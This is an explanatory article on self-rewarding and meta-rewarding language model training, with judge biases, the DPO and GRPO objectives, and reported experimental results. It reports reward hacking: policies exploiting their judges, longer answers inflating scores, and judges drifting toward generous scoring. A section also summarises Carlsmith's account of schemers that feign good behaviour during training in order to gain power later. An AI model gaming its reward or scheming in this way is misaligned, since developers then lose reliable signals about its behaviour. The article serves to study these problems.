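# Self-rewarding language models and judges trained alongside the policy: what objective is being specified?

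## Policies, judges and rewards: what is fixed and what changes in training

A self-rewarding language model grades its own answers during training and learns from the grades. More commonly, developers build a separate grader first, leave it unchanged, and train the model to earn high grades from it. Intermediate methods train a separate grader alongside the model. When the grader changes during training, a rising score is harder to interpret, because the answers may have improved or the grading may have shifted. Self-approval occurs when the scores a model gives its own answers rise without a matching rise in independently measured quality.

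### Policy, reward and episode

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to take high-reward actions more often. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself when it produces answers. The prompt is the situation, and the whole answer counts as one action.

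An episode is the set of actions that share a reward. In a classical exercise such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, an episode is a long series of small pushes. For chatbots, an episode is usually one prompt and one answer, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Lambert also notes that classical reinforcement learning treats the reward as a static part of the environment, outside the designer's control. No environment supplies a reward for a helpful paragraph, so developers have to build something that does.

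The judge is whatever assigns scores or preferences to the policy's answers during training. It can be a program that compares a final answer with the known solution, a neural network that outputs a single number (a reward model), or a language model prompted to give a verdict.

### Language models as judges

To use a language model as a judge, a developer writes a prompt with judging instructions, the user's question and one or more answers, then reads the verdict from the model's reply. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three versions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise comparison, the model picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. Reference-guided grading adds a correct solution to the prompt. Their pairwise prompt includes instructions to give a short explanation before the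 verdict and to ignore the order and length of the answers.

GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. But the instructions did not remove the judges' biases. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in under 24%. They also padded 23 answers by restating a numbered list without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%.

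In one of their tests, GPT-4 judged answers to ten maths questions, seeing the answers to each question in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Giving it a reference solution reduced that to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was shown had misled it. A model that judges its own outputs may therefore grade a task badly even if it can do the task.

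It was less clear whether judges favour their own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave themselves win rates 10% and 25% higher, respectively, than humans gave them. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they considered their data too limited to settle the question. Later work suggests the effect is real. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found it in recent models that judge images as well as text, along with the already known biases toward position and length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites a measurement in which self-preference did not correlate strongly with the judge's capability, so a more capable judge may be no less partial to its own writing. Such a bias misranks a few systems in an evaluation, but it does more damage in training because each update pushes the policy toward whatever the bias rewards.

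### Two update rules

A verdict changes nothing until an update rule turns it into new weights. Two rules recur in work on self-judging models, and both grew out of the same objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward and $\pi$ the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The second term measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

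Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that solves the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}.$$

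The last term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. The remainder is an implicit reward that we can compute from the policy's own probabilities, so no separate reward model is needed.

1. Sample two answers to a prompt.
2. Have a judge (human or machine) mark one as chosen, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$.
3. Compute each answer's implicit reward, that is, how much likelier the policy makes it than the reference model does.
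4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. The loss concerns only the gap between the two, however. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further, and that some of the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

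Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works with scores instead of pairs. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 in that paper's experiments), and the judge scores each. To calculate an answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every token of the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from the reference model keep the changes moderate. GRPO uses the group average as its estimate of the expected score, whereas PPO, an older algorithm, needed a second network about as large as the policy to estimate it.

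Suppose a judge gives four answers 8, 6, 6 and 4. The average is 6, and the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the judge gave 10, 8, 8 and 6 instead, the advantages would be the same. If it gave all four a 10, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't affect DPO either. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A judge that raises every score for a prompt by the same amount therefore makes the score curve go up without changing what the policy learns. The judge changes what the policy learns only if it ranks or spaces the answers to the same prompt differently.

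### Four arrangements of policy and judge

The judge and the policy are most loosely coupled when the judge is frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change while the policy trains. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard case. Developers sample pairs of answers to a prompt $x$ from a model, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model $r$ so that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. Then they freeze the reward model and train the policy. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the policy is the only part of the objective above that varies, since the reward model and the reference model are both fixed.

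Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept this structure but took part of the feedback from a separate language model. This model received a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to pick the less harmful reply. The probabilities it assigned to the two replies became the training label. Anthropic produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness this way, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted one preference model to the mixture, and then ran ordinary RLHF. The AI feedback was therefore collected before reinforcement learning began, and the policy trained against a reward model with fixed weights. The human comparisons served as an external anchor, meaning evidence about quality that comes from neither the policy nor its judge.

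A frozen judge can still fail in two related ways. The policy can exploit it by finding answers that it wrongly scores high. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, over-trained models began telling hostile users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", a stock phrase that the preference model scored higher than it deserved in context. The judge can also go stale, losing accuracy as the policy's answers drift away from those the judge learned from. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is partly meant to slow that drift. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the drift as a predictable consequence of fixing the evaluator and as the main reason to update it.

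The mildest remedy for a stale judge is to retrain it between rounds. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which the policy trains for a while, the reward model is retrained on the policy's new answers with 10% older data mixed in, and the policy then continues training against the updated scores. The reward model stays fixed within each round. A robotics survey, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), reports results for a similar method called RLER. Over two rounds with a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another. Refitting the reward model, rather than keeping it fixed, accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points of those gains. Two tasks are a small sample, but they suggest that a stale reward model measurably lowers success.

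A co-trained judge has its own parameters and learns in the same run as the policy. In *RLAnything* (2026), the policy's attempts at a task also help train the reward model, whose revised scores are then used to train the policy. Co-training can also be partial, as in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which trains the policy together with a generator of rubrics (lists of grading criteria) but uses a frozen judge in training the generator. There is no sharp line between co-training a judge and refreshing it between rounds, since the difference depends on how long the judge stays fixed.

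The judge is most tightly coupled to the policy when they share weights, with the developer prompting the policy to evaluate its own answers. Wang and colleagues present these self-rewarding systems as the last step in a progression that began with updating the evaluator, and warn that without outside evidence the loop can settle on shortcuts that both roles share. A co-trained judge changes through a training signal chosen for it, while a shared-weight judge can change as a side effect, because an update meant to improve the answers also alters the weights that produce the scores. Rewriting means that training changes the scoring function itself through these shared weights. DPO delays the effect because the model labels a batch of pairs before training on them, so the altered judge first appears in the next batch of labels. With GRPO and a live judge, the scoring can change from one step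 to the next.

| Arrangement | What stays constant | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | The judge, and so the score of any given answer | The policy, and with it the kind of answers that need scoring |
| Judge refreshed between rounds | The judge within each round | The policy throughout; the judge at the end of each round |
| Co-trained judge | The method for training the judge, and any external anchor | The policy and the judge, each with its own weights |
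| Shared-weight judge | The judging prompt, the update rule and any external anchor | One set of weights, and so both the answers and the scores |

### The goals that training might produce

Rewarding a behaviour does not determine what goal, if any, the trained model ends up with. In *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether advanced AIs might feign good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) uses two terms to sort the possibilities. The reward process is everything from the observation of the model's behaviour to the weight update, including the judge, the score and the update rule. The specified goal is the thing outside the reward process that the process rewards whenever nobody tampers with the process. If developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins, collecting gold coins is the specified goal, and the device that counts the coins is part of the reward process.

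Four kinds of model could do well in such training:

- A training saint pursues the specified goal directly. It is after gold coins and does not aim at the reward process.
- A model that learned some other goal pursues something that happened to go along with reward. If coins were the only gold objects around, it may have learned to seek gold objects in general.
- A reward-on-the-episode seeker understands that it is in training and aims at high reward on the current episode for its own sake. Coins matter to it only because the device counts them.
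- A schemer also aims at high reward in training, but does so in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Carlsmith defines an episode as the span over which training pushes the model to optimise, which may be longer than what programmers call an episode. The classes are idealised, and a real model could mix several of these motives.

As long as coins are the only gold objects available, all four models may behave alike. To distinguish the saint from the model that seeks gold objects, Carlsmith imagines a new environment where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins. The saint keeps collecting coins and earning reward, while the other model goes for the cupcakes and its reward drops. The comparison works because the device counts only coins in both environments.

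If the collector also does the counting, with the same weights that guide its collecting, an update that changes how it collects may also change what it counts as a coin. After enough updates, it might be counting cupcakes. A model that then goes for cupcakes earns high reward by the current count and looks like a saint, but by the original count it earns low reward and looks like a model with some other goal. Carlsmith doubts that even ordinary training has a single privileged specified goal, but the four classes assume a reward process that can be held constant while the circumstances vary. When a model is its own judge, the reward process changes along with the model, so it is no longer obvious what goal the training specifies or whether the four classes still divide up the possibilities.

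## Self-rewarding training: one model answers and scores

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced self-rewarding training in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They wanted to remove two limits of the usual frozen reward model: human preference data caps its quality, and it cannot improve while the policy does. Because judging an answer is an instruction-following task, they reasoned that training a model to follow instructions better might also make it a better judge.

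### Building the first judge

The starting point, M0, was Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta with no instruction training. It was prepared for the loop with two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked answers. One set contained 3,200 instructions, each with a top-ranked human answer.

The other set taught judging and was harder to build, because Open Assistant contains rankings but no scores or written verdicts. Yuan and colleagues had a model trained on the 3,200 instructions write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each ranked answer. They kept these verdicts only where the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also discarded some of the verdicts that gave a 4, because that was the most common score. This left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing.

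Fine-tuning M0 on both sets produced M1. The judging examples hardly affected the quality of its answers, but they raised its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs from 65.1% to 78.7%. They also increased the amount of training data the loop produced. In a control run without them, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and most of the scores it did give were 4. Tied scores yield no preference pairs, so the control run collected only 541 pairs in its first round and 429 in its second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main run.

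### One round of training

Each round turns the current model, M*t*, into the next one:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed instructions.
2. M*t* samples four answers to each prompt.
3. M*t* scores each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the pair is dropped.
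5. DPO training on these pairs produces the next model.

The judging prompt contains a rubric that adds up to five points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point requires a clear, well-organised and comprehensive answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth requires expert knowledge and no extraneous content. Before any training on judging examples, the same model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs under this rubric, but on only 26.6% under an earlier prompt that asked it to choose one of five described quality levels.

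The rejected answers matter too. Yuan and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on 11,254 answers that had scored a perfect 5, without any rejected answers. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, so it had not improved.

M1 labelled the pairs that trained M2, and M2 labelled the pairs that trained M3. The paper counts three iterations, but the first is the supervised training of M1, so the model learned from its own scores only twice. M2 was the only judge that had been through self-rewarding training before it labelled data, because M3's judgements were tested but not used for training.

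Within a round, the objective stays still. If $D_t$ is the set of pairs that M*t* wrote and ranked, the round computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;\, D_t).$$

The labels in $D_t$ stay fixed while the weights $\theta$ change during training, so each round works like training against a frozen judge. The objective changes only between rounds. M2 was trained toward the answers that M1 scored highly, and M3 toward the answers that M2 scored highly.

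### Results for answering and judging

Yuan and colleagues tested the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. They tested its judging against the human rankings they had held back.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Mean answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
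| Answer pairs ranked as humans ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers scored 5 that humans also ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

The win rate doubled, and in direct comparisons between M3 and M2, GPT-4 preferred M3 in 47.7% of cases and M2 in 12.5%. The authors found the same trend when they compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written which. The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning. Accuracy on several standard tests fell slightly, for example from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

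M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's, and language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain and that they did not examine whether the model was exploiting its own scoring.

Judging improved less. The 1,630 judging examples had raised pairwise agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added 1.7 and 1.3. Rank correlation with the human order also rose in both rounds, so the improvement is less likely to be noise. The share of top-scored answers that humans also ranked first fell by 1.1 points in the last round, but this is weak evidence of decline on such a small test set.

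After M1, the model trained on self-generated pairs of answers to ordinary prompts, with no judging data, so its judging changed only as a side effect of training the policy. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including the instruction to judge, but they did not test this explanation separately. Meta-rewarding, a later method, trains judging directly by having the model grade its own verdicts.

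Another limitation of the judging test is that it uses answers people wrote for Open Assistant, whereas during training the judge scores the model's own answers, which grew longer each round. A judge could improve on this test while getting worse at ranking the model's answers.

### What stays outside the loop

Although one model both answers and scores, four parts of the set-up do not change with it:

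- The rubric text is the same in every round. The written criteria stay constant while the model's way of applying them can change.
- The human rankings behind the judging examples are fixed. They influence later judges only through what M1 learned from them. The held-back rankings measure the judge but do not correct it.
- Llama 2-Chat writes the prompts, so the model being trained does not choose its own tasks. In a small trial, M1, M2 and M3 could all write new prompts, though M2 and M3 often went on to answer them as well.
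- Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, helps decide when to stop each round. Every 200 training steps, it compared the latest answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint.

Claude 2 and the human rankings are external checks on the loop. Claude 2 labels no training pairs, but it limits how long a round can continue after the answers stop improving by an outside standard. The published results therefore describe a loop with some outside supervision and don't show how it would behave without any.

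### Checking the judge for consistency

Nothing in the original loop checks whether a particular label is correct. Several later methods look for a second opinion inside the model itself.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared two judges that exist in any model trained this way: the model prompted to give a verdict, and DPO's implicit reward. They applied the original recipe to Mistral-7B, an open model about a tenth the size of Llama 2 70B. In every round, the two judges preferred different answers in roughly half of all pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

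Their method, SCIR, trains the two judges toward agreement. At each training step, both estimate the probability that one answer is better than another. When either estimate is above 0.7, an extra loss term pulls the other toward it. DPO then uses only the pairs where both judges rate the same answer higher. The current weights produce these labels at every step, so SCIR's objective also changes within a round.

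SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, which corrects for answer length, from 10.81% to 24.92% over three rounds. Plain self-rewarding moved it from 10.65% to 10.74%. Using a separate reward model trained on outside preference data brought it to 15.91%. SCIR also penalizes length and makes several smaller changes, but removing the length penalty in the last round lowered the win rate by only about 1.5 points.

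The same experiments suggest caution about the original AlpacaEval results, which were not corrected for answer length. On a version of Mistral-7B already trained to follow instructions, three rounds of plain self-rewarding raised the raw win rate from 16.14% to 28.44%. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% after one round and then fell to 24.01%, while the answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Most of the apparent gain on this model came from longer answers. The figures for Llama 2 70B may be inflated in the same way, by an unknown amount.

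Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, took the second opinion from the past. In each round, the current model and the previous round's model both rank the same five answers to each prompt. The method measures their agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It converts the average into a consistency rate $C = (\tau + 1)/2$ and trains on

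$$C \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{chosen over rejected}) + (1-C)\cdot \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{rejected over chosen}).$$

If $C$ is 0.9, the loss treats each label as 90% likely to be right. Training widens the gap between the two answers until the model's implied probability of preferring the chosen one reaches 90%, and narrows the gap if the probability goes higher. Ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap without limit, even when the two answers are about equally good.

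CREAM scores answers with the implicit DPO reward, because Wang and colleagues found that models with about 7 billion parameters judge poorly when prompted. They tested a small Llama 3 model on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions. With plain self-rewarding, its average accuracy fell from 80.99% at M2 to 68.59% at M6. Only 0.28 points of that loss had occurred by M3, so an experiment with three rounds could miss most of it. With CREAM, accuracy peaked at 83.65% at M4 and was still 82.73% at M6. Between M2 and M3, the consistency rate was 0.92 for CREAM and 0.46 for plain self-rewarding, slightly below the 0.5 expected from unrelated rankings.

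Agreement is useful evidence only if the two judges make different mistakes. A model that always prefers the longer answer would rank answers the same way in every round and get a perfect consistency rate. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, labels on which both internal judges agreed were more accurate than those of either judge alone, so the check removed some errors. CREAM also ranked answers more accurately than plain self-rewarding, but its accuracy stayed at or below 70%. An outside judge mattered most for the weaker model. On Llama 2, CREAM reached 50.51% average accuracy at M3, while the same kind of training with an external reward model and the correct answers to the benchmark questions reached 59.35%.

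*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses a different weakness. As a model improves, all its answers tend to score highly, so the chosen and rejected answers become harder to tell apart. The method restores the contrast by taking rejected answers from an earlier model and chosen answers from a later one. Changing only the source of the rejected answers brought substantial gains over plain self-rewarding.

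### Judging one step at a time

Self-rewarding had helped least with mathematics, where a single score for a long solution gives little information about which step went wrong. Such scores are also unreliable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions agreed with human judgements at a rate of 0.32, while its comparisons of two candidate steps agreed at a rate of 0.88.

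The method therefore applies self-rewarding to single steps. The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step and forms a preference pair with the candidate with the fewest. If all six tie, the model goes back one step and tries again. DPO then trains the model on the preference pairs, each in the context of the problem and the steps before it.

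With step-based self-rewarding, a 72-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9% at M1 to 60.6% at M4. With self-rewarding on whole answers, it fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. The difference is less firm than these averages suggest, because about four-fifths of the step-based gain came from two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where the model solved three more problems out of 30 and five more out of 40. On the four larger benchmarks, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 2.3 points. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved more with the step-based method, by 4.4 points compared with 1.2 for whole answers.

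The judge did not improve along with the answers. The larger model's accuracy in comparing steps was 95.6% at both M1 and M4, and the smaller model's went from 92.8% to 92.2%. Before the seed training, with three examples in the prompt, the larger model was 73.4% accurate and the smaller one 57.2%. The rise to M1 came from training on the seed data, which had outside sources. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate step checker on PRM800K, a public dataset of labelled reasoning steps, and kept only the verdicts that matched those of OpenAI's o1. The policy could thus improve for three rounds using a judge whose accuracy was high from the start and barely changed, so these gains did not depend on the improving judge that Yuan and colleagues had hoped for.

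### Where the method stands in 2026

By 2026, researchers were asking under what conditions self-rewarding works. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a version in which the reward is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The most informative experiments are in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026). Zhu, Jiang and colleagues ran the original method on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a safety task in which the judge marks each answer as safe or unsafe. GPT-5, as an outside judge, evaluated both the answers and the verdicts.

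Three of the four models improved over three rounds. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 89.9% to 92.2% on GPT-5's measure of answer quality. The fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. The two Llama models started with almost the same answer quality, but the larger model's verdicts initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the smaller model's. With CREAM, the smaller model's answer quality still fell, but only to 56.4%.

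Zhu and colleagues measure this agreement on answers the current policy has just written, which the original judging test did not do. To test whether agreement itself affects the outcome, they deliberately flipped some of Llama-3.1-8B's labels. With initial agreement reduced to 80.6%, three rounds of training improved answer quality by only 0.3 points. At 72.1%, quality fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0% it fell to 11.6%. Correcting some of the wrong labels instead raised final quality to 95.6%. The smaller Llama model showed a similar shift from improvement to decline at a somewhat different level of agreement, so no single threshold applies to every model.

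In a further comparison, corrupted labels did much more harm when the model that had learned from them also wrote the next set. After the same first update on the corrupted labels, one run continued with the model's current judgements, and another used a frozen copy of the original judge. Starting from 72.1% agreement, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points with the changing judge and by 0.1 with the frozen one. Starting from 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points.

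With uncorrupted labels, the changing judge had a small advantage. Its agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8% to 91.1%, while the frozen judge's stayed at 84.8%. Yuan and colleagues had hoped for this improvement in judging, here measured on the model's own answers. Yet final answer quality was only 0.7 points higher than with the frozen judge, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim that the difference is statistically significant. On this task, a changing judge carried a large risk if it started out unreliable, and little benefit otherwise.

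Developers can check which case they are in with fairly few outside labels. In one test, the typical error in estimating the judge's agreement was about one percentage point with 256 labels and about three with 32. These labels have to come from people or a stronger model, so even a loop meant to run on self-judgement needs outside evidence that its judge can be trusted.

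## Meta-rewarding training: the model also judges its own judgements

In the self-rewarding loop, the model's judging changed only as a side effect of learning to answer. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, first released in July 2024, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) set out to train it directly. They argued that if the judge does not improve, the policy soon stops improving too, or starts to exploit the judge's mistakes. Their method adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own judgements. The ones it prefers become examples of good judging for the next round.

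### How a round works

The starting point was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the self-rewarding work and then ran four rounds, each with 5,000 prompts. The judging prompt and its five-point rubric stayed the same as before. A full round has seven steps:

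1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. It judges each answer eleven times, and the average score becomes the answer's reward.
3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same prompt form a pair for training the policy.
4. For each prompt, the algorithm picks the answer whose eleven scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it.
5. The model, now prompted as a meta-judge, compares the judgements of that answer two at a time. Its prompt contains the rubric and asks which judgement applies it more accurately.
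6. The best and the worst judgement form a pair for training the judge.
7. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

Eleven judgements make 55 possible pairs, and the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders. Wu and colleagues offset any position bias by giving less weight to wins from the favoured position. If the judgement shown first wins 70% of the time, a win for the first judgement counts as 0.3 and a win for the second counts as 0.7.

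The weighted wins then go into an Elo calculation, a rating method familiar from chess. Each judgement $m$ gets a rating $\varepsilon_m$, and the algorithm chooses the ratings that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n),$$

where $B_{mn}$ is the weighted number of wins of judgement $m$ over judgement $n$. This is the logistic formula that RLHF applies to human comparisons, but here the comparisons come from the model itself.

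Only the first two rounds included pairs of judgements. The last two trained on pairs of answers alone.

### Keeping the answers short

Wu and colleagues changed how step 3 picks its pair, to stop answers from getting longer as they had in the original self-rewarding experiments. A parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets the width of two bands of scores, one extending down from the highest score, $S_{\max}$, and the other up from the lowest, $S_{\min}$. The chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least $S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$, and the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most $S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the chosen answer is the shortest with a score of 4.2 or more, and the rejected one is the longest with 3.8 or less. Setting $\rho$ to 0 turns the rule off.

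The meta-judge also preferred longer judgements, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgement exceeded a length limit. Both rules are part of the objective, but the researchers wrote them by hand, so training cannot change them, however much the judge changes.

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters through all four rounds. Without the rule in the last round, the meta-rewarding model's answers would have been 2,212 characters long instead of 2,003. The effect on quality was modest where Wu and colleagues measured it, in a self-rewarding model trained for comparison. Turning the rule off in that model's last round lowered its length-controlled win rate from 35.5% to 34.7%.

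### Better answers, for uncertain reasons

The comparison model went through the same four rounds but never trained on pairs of judgements. The table shows the results of both runs in per cent. "After seed training" means after fine-tuning on the judging examples.

| | Original model | After seed training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate, meta-rewarding | 22.9 | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
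| The same, self-rewarding | 22.9 | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4 on self-chosen pairs, meta-rewarding | 55.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| The same, self-rewarding | 55.8 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings, meta-rewarding | 62.8 | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| The same, self-rewarding | 62.8 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |

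Meta-rewarding raised the win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%, while self-rewarding reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions, the original model scored 20.6%, the meta-rewarding model 29.1% and the self-rewarding model 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. When Wu and colleagues used a large external reward model, Starling-RM-34B, as the judge for one round, the win rate fell to 24.6%, perhaps because Starling has its own length bias.

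It is harder to say how much of the lead over self-rewarding came from training the judge. After three rounds, the gap on AlpacaEval was only 0.6 points, and self-rewarding was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. Most of the final lead appeared in round 4, when neither run trained on judgements. The different length settings in that round ($\rho$ was 0.4 for meta-rewarding and 0.1 for self-rewarding) probably do not explain the gap, since the final answers were almost equally long and raising self-rewarding's $\rho$ to 0.3 brought its win rate only to 35.8%.

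Judge training may have helped after a delay. The judges that labelled the data for round 4 were produced in round 3, when the meta-rewarding judge was two to three points ahead on every test of judging. But the lead comes from one run of each method, and most of it appeared in a single round.

### A small and unstable gain in judging

Wu and colleagues tested the judge in three ways. In the first, each judge ranked seven answers written by the original model, and GPT-4 compared the highest-ranked answer with the lowest. Agreement with GPT-4 ended at 64.50% for meta-rewarding and 64.44% for self-rewarding. The meta-rewarding judge reached that level sooner, but the self-rewarding judge caught up without training on any judgements. Each judge's rankings determined which pairs it was tested on, so the two figures don't measure agreement on exactly the same pairs.

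The second test used 170 fixed pairs on which GPT-4 had given the same verdict in both orders. The meta-rewarding judge did better on this test, with 57.4% agreement with GPT-4 against 53.0%. But the original model had already reached 56.0%, so four rounds of training raised agreement by the equivalent of two or three pairs.

The third test compared the judge with human rankings from Open Assistant. Agreement fell to 57.7% after the first round of judge training, rose to 66.6% after the second, and then fell to 63.0%, almost the same as the original model's level. The preprint, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), acknowledges that the improvement did not last and suggests that the model's answers had become less like those people write. It also lists the judge's limited progress on answers from other sources as a weakness. The conference version, published a year later, gives the same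 figures but omits both remarks.

The judge kept changing after its own training had stopped. In rounds 3 and 4, Wu and colleagues trained the model only on pairs of answers, yet the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on self-chosen pairs rose by 2.9 points and its agreement with humans fell by 3.7. The policy and the judge share weights, so training the policy also changes the judge.

### Why the scores went up

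The meta-judge changed even more than the judge. Before the first round, when two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score in 63.0% of cases. After one round, it did so in 97.7%, so its choice depended on little more than which score was higher. If an answer deserves a 3 and two judgements score it 3 and 4, the meta-judge will almost always prefer the 4, and DPO will then train the judge to score more generously.

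A good meta-judge would sometimes prefer a higher score because it is more accurate, but it seems unlikely that the highest score was the most accurate nearly every time. The judgements being compared are all of the same answer, which the algorithm picked because its scores varied widely.

Position bias grew as well. The judgement shown first won 43.9% of comparisons before the first round and 68.1% after it. When both judgements gave the same score, its share rose from 47.8% to 87.8%. The weighting keeps this bias from favouring any particular judgement, because if each of two judgements wins once from first place, the results cancel, but the comparison then provides no information. The meta-judge therefore added little when the scores were equal, and when they differed it mostly picked the judgement with the higher score. Wu and colleagues say that position bias hindered further improvement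 in the third round.

To test how training affected the judge, successive versions of the model scored answers written by the original model. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. Because the same unchanged model wrote the answers each time, the rise reflects a change in how the judge scores rather than better answers.

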